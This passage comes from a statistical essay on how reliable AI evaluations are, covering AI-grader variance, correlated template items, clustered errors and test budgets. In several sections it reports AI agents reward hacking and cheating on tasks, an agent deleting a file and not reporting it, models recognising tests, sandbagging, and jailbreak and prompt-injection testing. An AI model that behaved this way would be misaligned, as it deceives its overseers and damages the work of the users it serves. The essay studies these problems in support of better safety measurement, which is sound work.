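Error variance = I / items + G / graders + X / (items × graders)

I and G measure how differently the models respond to items and to graders, as before. X covers whatever depends on the combination of model, item and grader, including random variation in the grader's scores. With one grader, the middle term is just G. As the number of items grows, the other two terms approach zero, so reliability approaches:

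Single-grader limit = M / (M + G)

Here M is again the variance of the real differences between the models or systems. For MT-Bench with all nine graders in the pool, Anand's results imply that M is about 0.044, G 0.029, I 0.29 and X 0.37, in squared points on the 0–5 scale. Those values give the following reliabilities:

| Questions | One grader | Two graders |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
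| 80 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Two graders with 30 questions do almost as well as one grader with 1,000.

The nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another grader that ran through a different provider. Few evaluators would choose those three, so Anand treats the six current models as the main result. This table shows the single-grader limit for both pools, and how many graders it would take to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions, if each grader scored every answer three times:

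| Questions from | Limit, nine graders | Limit, six current graders | Current graders needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 |

On MT-Bench, one current grader cannot reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions, while five graders reach it with 30. The limit for one grader is 0.798, just short of 0.8, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87. Every test has such a limit, but on the other three sets it is high enough that one good grader can pass 0.8.

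These limits may be too high for a test that compares models. On MT-Bench, more than half of the variance between systems came from the prompt configurations, which gave the graders extra differences to detect. When Anand ranked only the models, the nine-grader limit fell from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2.

G also sets the smallest gap between two systems that a single grader can detect at the 5% level:

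Smallest detectable gap = 1.96 × √(2G)

For MT-Bench with the nine-grader pool, that is about 0.47 points on the 0–5 scale, even with unlimited questions. With the benchmark's usual 80 questions, it is 0.54. Anand found 17 published papers that reported an improvement on MT-Bench, and every improvement was smaller than 0.54. The median was 0.17.

Human graders have a limit too. Anand analysed an older summarisation test that both people and AI models had graded. The ratio of G to M was 0.07 to 0.13 for the AI graders, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The formula therefore limits reliability to about 0.9 with a single AI grader, 0.75 with a single expert and 0.60 with a single crowd worker. But a reliable grader can still make the same errors repeatedly, and adding AI graders and items improved the AI graders' reliability much more than their agreement with the experts.

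### Comparing two responses at a time

Graders disagree less when they choose the better of two answers than when they score each answer separately. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. Four graders saw each pair of answers in both orders and picked the better one. The single-grader limit rose to 0.986. The final calculation used only 11 systems, but the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.934, is above every limit in the table. Without the models from 2023, the estimates were still above 0.95.

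In pairwise grading, the graders favoured whichever answer they saw first. Overall, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer was shown first than when it was shown second. The difference was 25 points for one system, so the bias varies between systems and does not cancel when evaluators compare them. Evaluators can remove most of the bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

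The reliability limit is high partly because the systems differed so much, with win rates from 10 to 87%. By the same formula, a single grader could not detect a gap smaller than about 9 points in win rate, even with unlimited questions. A single grader can therefore separate a weak model from a strong one but may not separate two close competitors.

An evaluator could use a model's safety win rate against a fixed baseline as S in the residual score. This would show which model behaves more safely but not whether either is safe enough, because one model still wins even if both help with a crime.

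### Better scoring rules and better items

Anand used one general set of scoring rules for all four item sets. MT-Bench has its own instructions, a 10-point scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. Switching to these, with the same systems, questions and eight graders, raised the reliability limit from 0.623 to 0.798 at no extra cost per question. The number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3.

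Safety evaluators can rarely write a single reference answer, but they can give graders more specific criteria. Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiment on MindEval, a test of mental-health support that scores empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Four of the five graders ranked the models in the same order, whereas on MT-Bench three different models came first, depending on the grader. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the specific criteria may have reduced the influence of each grader's stylistic preferences.

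Choosing items that separate the models well also raises the limit, because it increases M. Anand had five systems answer 71 candidate questions and kept the 38 on which their scores differed most. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the nine graders, scored these answers. In the main study, M was about ten times as large on the selected questions as on MT-Bench. The other variances also rose, so the limit increased less than it would have from the change in M alone, and with all nine graders it was still below Arena-Hard's.

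When items are inexpensive to generate, an evaluator can improve a test by generating 10,000 and keeping the best 500. But this selection changes what the test measures. It would discard a request that every model handles badly, which may be the one a developer most needs to know about. For a residual score, the selected items should separate models of similar capability. Otherwise they may mainly measure capability, and the capability line will remove much of the extra variance.

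### Graders on safety tests

Safety researchers rarely publish enough scores to estimate the limit. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* is an exception, although it varied the wording of one grader's instructions instead of the grader. A Claude model judged six models' responses to 400 harmful requests under 12 wordings. The share it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1.

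If each wording counts as a separate grader, these results give a reliability limit of about 0.85. A change of wording typically moved a model's harmful rate by 3.6 points relative to the others. The limit is fairly high because the models' average harmful rates varied widely, from 1.6% to 26.2%. If their real rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points and the effect of wording stayed the same, the limit would be 0.40.

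*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI graders with people, collecting human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four specialised safety graders did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. For plain harmful requests, one grader correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

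The graders would look better on an ordinary test than those figures suggest, because people labelled only responses that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful. That left out most of the easy refusals. The four graders were also older and smaller than the models many evaluators now use. Still, the results show that a grader's accuracy can depend on the model it grades.

Extra attempts can make grading errors worse. In a Best-of-N attack, software sends many altered versions of a request and succeeds if the grader marks any response as harmful. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one in a set of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N looked like the most effective attack before the researchers corrected for these errors and the least effective afterward.

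In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models grade 3,000 messages that the same models had written to users seeking emotional support or coaching. Gemini gave its own messages an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two graders gave them an average of 3.16. Keeman and Keeman, whose company was introducing its own grader, describe the difference as self-preference. But their averages imply that Gemini also scored the other models' messages about 0.56 points higher than the other graders did, so favouritism toward its own messages accounts for only about 0.4 points of the difference.

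The same calculation shows that Claude favoured its own messages, although they had found no favouritism. Claude was about 0.9 points stricter than the other graders on the other models' messages, but only 0.1 points stricter on its own. An evaluator has to subtract a grader's general leniency or strictness before looking for bias.

Self-preference does not explain every difference between graders. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), graders from OpenAI and Google judged whether AI counsellors' replies were harmful. They agreed on 62% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 and 41% of those from Llama 3.1, which comes from neither company.

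### Mistakes that graders share

Dividing G by the number of graders works if each grader's preferences are independent of the others'. Anand checked this by averaging graders in groups of two and three, and the variance fell by almost exactly the predicted amount. Evaluators can get much of this benefit without having every grader read every response. Zhu and colleagues rotated five graders across the answers, which kept the number of judgments the same as with one grader. With five judgments per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 20% of trials with rotating graders, compared with 51% with a single grader.

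Averaging across graders removes only the errors on which they differ. A preference they all share, such as one for polite refusals, still counts as part of M.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often graders make the same mistakes. On a test with known answers, nine graders were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391. For k graders with an average correlation of r, the number of independent graders that would carry the same information is:

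Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.391 between graders, nine graders were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent graders. Even an unlimited panel with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to 3.51 independent graders.

This overlap harms a residual score only where it favours particular models. Some of it comes from items that every grader misjudges whichever model answers, and these two figures do not separate that harmless part from the rest.

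Evaluators cannot find a grader's bias by checking whether it agrees with itself. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered a Qwen grader's temperature from 1 to 0 and found that it almost always repeated its verdicts, but the effect of rewording its instructions became nearly five times as large. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Zhu (2026) calculated a standard measure of internal consistency for Claude Haiku 4.5's marks on a test of short science answers. It was 0.522, against 0.523 for error-free marks, although 4.7% of Haiku's verdicts were wrong.

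Human labels provide a better check. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends having a person and an AI grade the same sample of responses. A regression with a term for each combination of grader and model then shows whether the AI grader marks some models up or down, and how uncertain that result is.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to set the weights for a panel of three AI graders in a child-safety test. Claude Opus 4.6 received a weight of 70%, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5%. The panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another (0.55 and 0.52 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that the panel is reasonably accurate on average, but it could still be less accurate for one model than for another.

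### When the limit does not apply

The single-grader limit disappears if scoring requires no judgment. Software can check whether an AI agent made a forbidden payment or deleted a file it had been told to keep. Software can also compare multiple-choice answers with a key, which is how Gringras scored three of four safety measures. The same rule applies to every model, so G is zero. In the earlier example with one wording and 20 item families, this would raise the highest possible reliability from 0.69 (9/13) to 0.82 (9/11). The remaining error comes from wording and item families, which the scoring method does not affect.

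A reference answer can bring an AI grader close to that. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, gave three graders from different companies the same reference answers. One grader was about 2.4 points stricter than the other two, but all three ranked the five models in the same order.

Scoring rules can still treat models differently by accident, for example when a keyword search misclassifies a refusal. But an evaluator can fix a faulty program more easily than they can change an AI grader's preferences.

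A rule also covers only what its author thought to check. If an agent tries to make a forbidden payment but enters the wrong account number, the balance does not change and the software records a pass. An AI grader that read the agent's actions would probably notice the attempt. An evaluator can use software to check the outcome and an AI grader to look for attempts. If the two scores are reported separately, the grader's preferences affect only one of them.

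## New items drawn from the same source

An evaluator who wants 10,000 items may write 20 templates and fill in the details with software, or ask one AI model for thousands of variations on a few themes. The items are new, but many of them test nearly the same thing. A model that handles one template badly will tend to fail hundreds of items for the same reason. The 10,000 items may therefore provide no more information than a few hundred unrelated ones.

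### Why similar items stop adding information

Let r be the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same template. Suppose a model fails 10% of items overall and r is 0.1. If it fails one item from a template, its chance of failing another from that template rises from 10% to 19%. If r were 0, the chance would stay at 10%, and if r were 1, the model would either pass every item from the template or fail every one.

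The error in the average follows from adding up the items. Each of the n items contributes its own variance, σ², and shares a covariance of rσ² with each of the n − 1 others. The total score therefore has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives:

Variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ² / n

More items shrink only the second term, so the variance can't fall below rσ². At a pass rate of 90%, σ² is 0.09. If r is 0.1, the floor is 0.009, which corresponds to a standard error of 9.5 points, the same as 10 independent items would give. In general, correlated items can't give a more precise score than 1/r independent ones, and the same limit applied to a panel of correlated graders. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many correlated observations match a given number of independent ones. When r is 0.1, matching nine independent observations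 takes 81 correlated ones.

### Ten thousand items from 20 templates

Most tests have more than one template. If items are correlated only within families, the formula for the effective number of graders applies to each family. Adding up the families gives:

Effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of items and m is the number in each family. With 10,000 items from 20 templates, m is 500. If r is 0.1, the effective number of items is 10,000/(1 + 499 × 0.1), or about 196. At a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is then 2.1 points. An evaluator who treated the items as independent would calculate 0.3 points, which is one-seventh as large.

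The same 10,000 items are worth much more when they come from more templates:

| Templates | Items per template | Effective number of items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 196 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 917 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,263 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.3 |

Generating another 10,000 items from the original 20 templates would raise the effective number of items from 196 to 198, whereas writing 20 new templates and generating 500 items from each would raise it to 392.

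Safety tests are especially likely to have this problem because, as Kaur notes, their prompts tend to come from a modest number of templates and sets of paraphrases. The loss is most serious for rare failures. If 3,000 items were uncorrelated and produced no failures, they would put a model's failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. If those items came from 30 templates and r were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 275 independent items, and the limit would be closer to 1 in 90. Kaur treats this conversion to independent items as a rough guide and prefers a statistical model in which each family has its own failure rate.

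### How strongly items are correlated in practice

An evaluator can allow for the correlation after a test without knowing r in advance. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of items in the same family, the evaluator multiplies the two items' distances from the average score. The product is positive when both items are above average or both are below, so families that rise and fall together produce a large positive sum. Adding this sum to the ordinary variance gives:

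Clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of the products, counting each pair twice) / n²

Miller applied this to Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks with natural families. Two of them ask several questions about each passage of text, and the third, MGSM, asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors shows roughly how many independent questions each benchmark was worth:

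| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation, but the result is unreliable when there are few families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a test has 20 families and the items within each are strongly correlated, the effective number of data points is closer to 20 than to 10,000.

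Results on problems from the same template can have correlations much stronger than 0.1. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turns school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

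That ratio is higher than the formula for the effective number allows. Under the formula, families of ten could raise the standard deviation by a factor of at most √10, or 3.16, even if r were 1. The formula assumes an endless supply of templates, but when a test uses most of a limited supply, the set of templates chosen can vary little by chance. When Qiu allowed for this, data from 15 questions predicted a ratio of 3.49 for the other questions, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and single predictions were off by up to 16%. An evaluator can therefore use a small pilot to find out that a test has too few templates.

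*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case. Its questions come from a set of written rules, with about 45 questions per rule on average. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule was 0.87 to 0.91. As a result, the roughly 5,000 questions gave only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error was ±7.5 points, compared with ±1.2 if all the questions had been independent.

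None of these benchmarks tests safety, and r may be lower when an AI writes a new plot for each scenario. But r is unlikely to be zero if all the scenarios start from one description of the behaviour, as they do in Bloom.

### Which family effects change rankings

*DiagnosticIQ* concludes from the wider margin that three leading models within a point of one another cannot be told apart. That may well be true, but a margin of ±7.5 points on each model's score doesn't prove it, because rules that are equally hard for all three models don't affect the gaps between their scores.

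The running example with 20 templates shows how much this matters. At a pass rate of 90% and an r of 0.1, the variance between families is 0.009, or 90 in squared percentage points. Suppose 70 of the 90 comes from templates that are hard or easy for every model, and 20 from differences in how models handle a template. This second part is the F in the general error formula. If two models answer the same items, the first part cancels. With unlimited items from each of 20 templates, the standard error of the gap between the models is:

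√(2 × 20/20) ≈ 1.4 points

If the models shared none of their difficulties, all 90 would count and the standard error would be 3 points. Miller's formula for comparing two models accounts for shared difficulties because it applies the clustering to the difference between their scores on each item. An evaluator may dismiss a real gap as noise by using only the single-model formula, or report a gap that would disappear with 20 different templates by ignoring families altogether.

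These differences are likely to matter in safety testing because developers train against particular dangers. One model may have been trained to refuse harmful requests framed as fiction, and another to refuse people who pose as doctors. If a template uses one of these tricks, every item made from it would favour the model trained against that trick.

### Tests written by one model

Even when a test has thousands of templates, a single AI model may have written all the items. The items may then share vocabulary and plot patterns that favor some of the models being tested.

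Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this using translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that have little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. Each model came first on its own test (1 is the best possible rank):

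| Author and grader | Gemini's average rank | GPT-4.1's average rank | Claude's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Some of this advantage arises because models prefer their own translations when grading. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, Xu and colleagues had a separate program grade the translations. With that grader, GPT-4.1 kept about four-fifths of its advantage on its own test, Gemini about half and Claude about a sixth.

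The researchers told the models to vary the topic, length and style, but each model's texts still resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts repeated phrases over and over, and models translated their own garbled texts better than the other models did. Models rarely write so badly in English, and Xu and colleagues expect these patterns to be minimal in languages with plenty of training data. Most English safety tests should therefore have a weaker version of the problem, although the researchers also found self-bias on open-ended questions like those in Chatbot Arena.

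*RankJudge* (2026) found a narrower effect in English. It tests how well models judge conversations generated by another model. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th among 21 models and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The order of the other models barely changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The second test had only 131 pairs of conversations, so chance may explain part of the movement, but it is unlikely to explain why the two generators moved most.

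Other studies disagree about how general the problem is. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh conflicting social duties, GPT-4.1 had no clear advantage on scenarios it had written, and the models ranked in much the same order when another model wrote them. *Silencer* (2025) used seven models to both write and take tests. Some did worse than expected on most of the generated tests, whichever model wrote them. An evaluator could remove a single model's bias towards itself by leaving that model out of the ranking or by using several models to write the items. Neither step would help a model that does badly on machine-written items in general.

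### One subject or one idea of danger

Items can also resemble one another in their subject matter. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested how much the subject affects performance when the task stays the same. They asked four models to count the entries in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. The entries were separated by vertical bars, and none were repeated. The gap between a model's best and worst subject was 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

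The headline figure of more than 40% comes from one model. The two smallest gaps may be mostly chance. The published figures imply about 80 lists per subject, and with that many lists and an accuracy near 50%, the best and worst of six equally hard subjects would typically differ by about 14 points. The larger gaps are real, and simple explanations for them failed. Giving the lists equal numbers of tokens did not close them, and neither did marking the start and end of each item for o3 and Claude.

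Ríos-García and colleagues also compared versions of a smaller model after training on different sets of 60,000 examples. None of the training was about counting, but it changed which subjects the model counted well, and the changes differed between datasets. If two developers' models are weak on different subjects because of their training, the evaluator's choice of subject can decide which model ranks higher. A safety test in which every agent works at a bank could have the same problem, although counting errors are only indirect evidence about refusals or cheating.

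The test author's idea of danger is harder to vary than the subject, because it determines what counts as a failure. In a small experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would evaluate its ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, the model used the engine in none of five games. The drop from 20 out of 20 is clear, but five games are too few to show that the behaviour had disappeared, since a model that still used the engine 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five.

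An evaluator could generate 10,000 games with the original instruction and measure a rate near 100% very precisely, but the extra games would not settle whether that rate shows a failure. Someone who thinks a model's tools may fairly count as part of its ability would still say that the test had measured the effect of an ambiguous instruction. Someone more worried about what the final answers left out would still call the result a failure.

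### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how much a test with few scenarios can establish. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a good score. A model's result is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the items private so they stay out of training data.

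According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

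Running a scenario five times repeats one item, just as rerunning a fixed test repeats the same questions. Two attempts at the same problem share its difficulty, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains, so their results are correlated. If the correlation between runs of one scenario is 0.5, then 25 scenarios with five runs each are worth 125/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 42 independent runs. Unlimited repeats of those scenarios would raise that only to 50, while adding 25 new scenarios with five runs each would raise it to about 83.

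The largest gaps are too wide for this to matter. In the worst case, every run of a scenario has the same result, so each model has only 25 useful observations. The standard error is then 9.7 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.8 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the 62-point gap between them is more than six standard errors. Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble each other, but if the 11 environments were the only independent observations, the gap would still be about four standard errors.

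Smaller gaps are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its gap of 3.3 points from Astra is borderline at best. In the worst case, the 12 points between Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash would be less than one standard error. The results separate models that rarely cheat from models that often do, but do not support a precise ranking within either group.

These calculations all treat the scenarios as a random sample from a larger population, but Gray Swan's researchers chose and wrote them. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but another company might call it carelessness and leave it out. The mix of scenarios can also affect the ranking because models break rules in different ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier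 AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in results from the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment.

Models can rank differently on a different hazard. The tracker also tests indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test, although they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A safety score that averaged the two tests would depend on the weight given to each, no matter how many scenarios each had.

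Gray Swan gets more varied ideas from public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave. In its reported results for 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once. Nearly three-quarters never found a failure, which suggests that a test based on one person's idea of what might go wrong can miss a lot.

### Precision and coverage

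The effective number of items measures how precisely a test estimates the average for its own pool of possible items. It does not measure coverage, which is whether that pool includes the situations in which the model fails.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the requests that a generator writes, and on 20% of another kind of request that the generator never writes but that makes up 2% of real use. With 100,000 independent items, the evaluator would report a failure rate of 0.10%, with a margin of error of ±0.02 points. The rate in real use would be 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 0.5%, five times as high. The margin of error is correct for the generator's requests, so nothing in the results would reveal the higher rate in real use.

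Agents working in groups show how large such a gap can be. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheating had succeeded, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A generator that wrote only single-agent scenarios would miss most of this behaviour.

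Easy tasks can hide failures in the same way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because they could no longer find an honest solution. If a generator makes only tasks that the models can finish honestly, the strongest models will look better than they should. An easy pool may distort residual scores as well as raw ones, because a task's difficulty depends on the capability of the model attempting it.

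### When models recognize the test

The most awkward gap in coverage occurs when a model can tell that it is being tested, because every item then measures its behavior in tests, while the evaluator wants to know how it behaves outside them. In *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a study of four models under pressure to pass coding tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation.

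Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognizes as tests and 10% of those it takes to be real. If it recognizes a share q of the items, the test will measure:

Measured rate = q × 1% + (1 − q) × 10%

However many items the test has, it gives the correct figure of 10% if the model recognizes none of them, but 5.5% if it recognizes half and 1% if it recognizes all.

Recognition can also change rankings. If two models both misbehave at these rates, but one recognizes 90% of the items and the other 30%, their measured rates would be 1.9% and 7.3%, even though they would behave identically in real use. Using a single generator may make this worse, because a model that has learned to spot one sign of an artificial scenario, such as an oddly convenient password in an email, may find the same sign in thousands of items.

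A model can recognize a test without knowing how to do well on it. Forkast describes how Apollo, an AI safety organisation, tested a model for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, and its strategies did not work. Recognition can therefore raise or lower a score, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by assuming that every model behaves better when it suspects a test.

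## Dividing a testing budget among items, wordings and graders

An evaluator with money left can spend it on more items, wordings, graders or item families. Each reduces a different error, so the best choice depends on which error is largest. Evaluators can find that out with a design study, in which they run a small pilot, estimate how much variance comes from each source, and predict from these estimates the error of larger tests before paying for them.

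### Estimating the errors from a pilot

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to AI marking of a language exam and calls the two stages a G (generalizability) study and a D (decision) study. The pilot works best if every grader scores every model's responses, because otherwise a low score could come from either a strict grader or a weak model.

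Suppose two graders score the same responses from three invented models, with so many items that sampling error is negligible:

| Model | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Fir | 88 | 84 | 86 |
| Oak | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| Average | 88 | 84 | 86 |

Grader 1's scores average 2 points above the overall average, and grader 2's average 2 points below it. If the graders differed only in strictness, Elm would get 91 and 87. Its actual scores differ from these by +1 and −1. Fir's scores fit exactly, and Oak's are off by −1 and +1. The squares of these six gaps add up to 4. With three models and two graders, only (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2 of the gaps can vary freely, so the model-by-grader variance, G, is 4/2 = 2.

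The variance of the three models' averages is 9. Each average covers two graders, so G/2 = 1 of that comes from the graders' preferences, leaving 8 for the real differences between models. The predicted reliability with k graders is therefore 8/(8 + 2/k), which is 0.80 for one grader, 0.89 for two and 0.94 for four.

Real pilots have more sources of error, so analysts estimate them all in one regression. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings, two graders and three repeats of each combination, or about 540 calls to AI models. Estimates from so few calls are rough, but the evaluator mainly needs to know which error to reduce first. In Messing's simulations, pilots usually identified the best way to spend the remaining budget when one source of error clearly dominated. They did little better than chance when two options would have helped equally, but in that case the wrong choice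 makes little difference.

A pilot on one kind of model is a less reliable guide to another kind. When Messing used variances from a simulated steady model to predict those of a noisier one, the predictions were off by 55 to 59%. Predictions of the steady model's variances from the noisier one's were off by more than 100%. The recommendation for how to spend the budget was still wrong only 9 to 13% of the time.

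### Error bars that miss more often as tests grow

Because an ordinary 95% confidence interval counts only the variation between items, a longer test narrows it around the result for one wording and one grader. Let s be the standard error from items and b the typical gap between that result and the average over all suitable wordings and graders. If both errors are normally distributed, the interval contains the wider average with this probability:

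Coverage = P(|Z| < 1.96 × s / √(s² + b²))

Z is a standard normal variable. For a pass rate of 90% and a b of 2 points, coverage falls quickly:

| Items | s (points) | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 23% |

Messing found the same pattern by simulating 1,000 tests at each of several sizes. With one wording, one grader and one temperature, coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Including the variance from wording raised it to 52%, adding graders raised it to 84%, and adding temperature raised it to about 95%. He enlarged some of these variances to make each step visible, so 5% is not typical of real tests.

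He also ran a simulation with real data, using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena that three AI graders had judged under five wordings. Intervals based on one grader and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but only 78% coverage with 2,000. Coverage stayed at or above 95% for intervals that included the other errors.

Some published error bars leave out even the variation between items. Those on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The original bars made those four gaps look more certain than they were, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal.

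Developers can also exploit errors that do not shrink. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the top score. Messing estimated the gain from picking the luckiest of 27 variants, with 3,464 votes or AI verdicts for each. The gain was 10 rating points with human voters, 41 with one AI grader and one wording, and 7 with three AI graders and five wordings.

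### Graders and wordings on AILuminate

Messing's safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also paid his salary for the work. He collected four models' responses to 36 requests covering 12 kinds of hazard. After he dropped three refusals, 141 items remained, each a request with one model's response. Three AI graders judged each item under five wordings of their instructions and three temperatures, eight times per combination, for a total of 50,760 verdicts. About 94% of the items were safe.

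The estimated safe rate had a standard error of 1.9 points. Differences in the graders' general strictness made up 43.8% of the estimate's variance, differences between items 20.8%, and disagreements between graders over particular items 16.7%. Graders reacting differently to a change of wording made up 12.4%, and wording on its own less than 0.5%.

These shares are for the average, but in single verdicts, random variation between repeats made up 21% of the variance and grader strictness only 0.8%. Averaging divides the variance from repeats by 50,760 and the variance from strictness by only three. An evaluator who looked only at single verdicts might therefore pay for repeats that hardly make the score more reliable.

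To predict another design, the evaluator multiplies each share by the number that divided it in the pilot, then divides by the number in the new design. For example, the pilot had 15 combinations of wording and grader, so the wording-by-grader variance for a single combination is 12.4 × 15 = 186, on a scale where the pilot's total variance is 100. This table does the calculation for the four largest sources:

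| Design | Graders | Wording by grader | Items | Item by grader | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 grader | 131.4 | 186.0 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 388.3 | 100% |
| The same, unlimited items | 131.4 | 186.0 | 0 | 0 | 317.4 | 90% |
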